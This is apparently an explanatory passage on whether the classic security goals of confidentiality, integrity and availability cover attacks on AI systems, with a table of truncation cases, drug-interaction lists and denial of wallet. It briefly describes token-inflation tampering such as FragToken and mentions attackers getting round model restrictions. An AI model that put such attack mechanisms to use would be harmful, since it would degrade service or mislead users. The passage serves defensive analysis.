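| No answer, because the reasoning used up the limit | Yes | Availability |
| The first half of an essay, ending in mid-sentence | Yes | Availability |
| Seven of twelve drug interactions, in a list that looks complete | No | Integrity |
| A data file so damaged that the program reading it reports an error | Yes | Availability |
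| A data file with missing entries that the program accepts | No | Integrity |

An incomplete list of drug interactions can mislead a patient even though each statement in it is true. If the patient knows that the list is incomplete, they can ask for the rest. Otherwise, they may conclude that a dangerous combination is safe.

An operator can turn many integrity failures into milder availability failures by marking every answer that reached a limit. Many services for programmers already report why an answer ended, but this helps only if the application checks the reason and tells the user. In a car, an object detector that reaches its limit on boxes should likewise warn the rest of the software that there may be more objects.

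Tampering can also make a token limit cut off answers that would normally fit. Suppose a service allows 4,096 tokens per response and the answer to a user's question needs 3,000. If an attack like FragToken multiplies the token count by 2.46, the same text needs 7,380 tokens. The limit still protects the servers, but the user receives only the first 55 percent of the answer. Such cutoffs may explain why the visible text in the FragToken experiment, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, was 10.3 percent shorter than normal, although there could be other causes.

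### Are three goals enough?

The argument for keeping the three goals is that they can describe almost all of these cases if the means and the end of an attack are recorded separately. Gu and colleagues adopt NIST's three goals and treat tampering as a way of delivering an attack, not as a separate kind of harm. A defender can use the means to decide where to look, since an input filter can't find a change in a model's parameters, and the end to choose controls that limit the damage. For example, an output limit stops a model that never ends its answers, whether the cause is a strange prompt, a poisoned training example or a few changed bits.

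In the phone study, Wang and colleagues also start from the traditional three goals and see the problem as neglect of availability. On this view, researchers needed to take availability more seriously rather than add a fourth goal.

Others have found three goals too few. In 1998, long before these attacks existed, the American security researcher Donn Parker proposed adding authenticity, utility, and possession or control. Utility means that information is useful for its purpose. His example is an encrypted file whose owner has lost the key. The file is still secret, unaltered and available, but it is useless. A chatbot that promptly refuses every question is in a similar position. Still, "availability" can cover the chatbot if it means access to a useful service and not just to a server that responds.

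NIST's 2025 classification also goes beyond the three goals by adding misuse enablement for generative AI, where an attacker gets around a model's restrictions to produce harmful material. This addition has little to do with time or energy, but it indicates that NIST doesn't consider the list closed.

Safety is a stronger candidate. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), list safety as a separate property alongside availability and integrity, and define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Safety and availability can conflict. A car that stops whenever its camera data is late is less available than one that keeps driving, but it is usually safer.

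Safety describes the consequences of a breach, which depend on where the system is, so it isn't a fourth security goal in the same sense as the other three. The same attack that freezes a robot may be harmless in an empty warehouse and deadly in an operating theatre. Engineers need safety as a separate requirement, but a catalogue of attacks can record it as an outcome.

Denial of wallet breaches none of the three goals as long as the owner can pay the bill. No secrets leak, the data and answers stay correct, and every user gets a prompt reply, but the owner loses money. This is a good reason to keep a separate category for cost, as MITRE's catalogue does.
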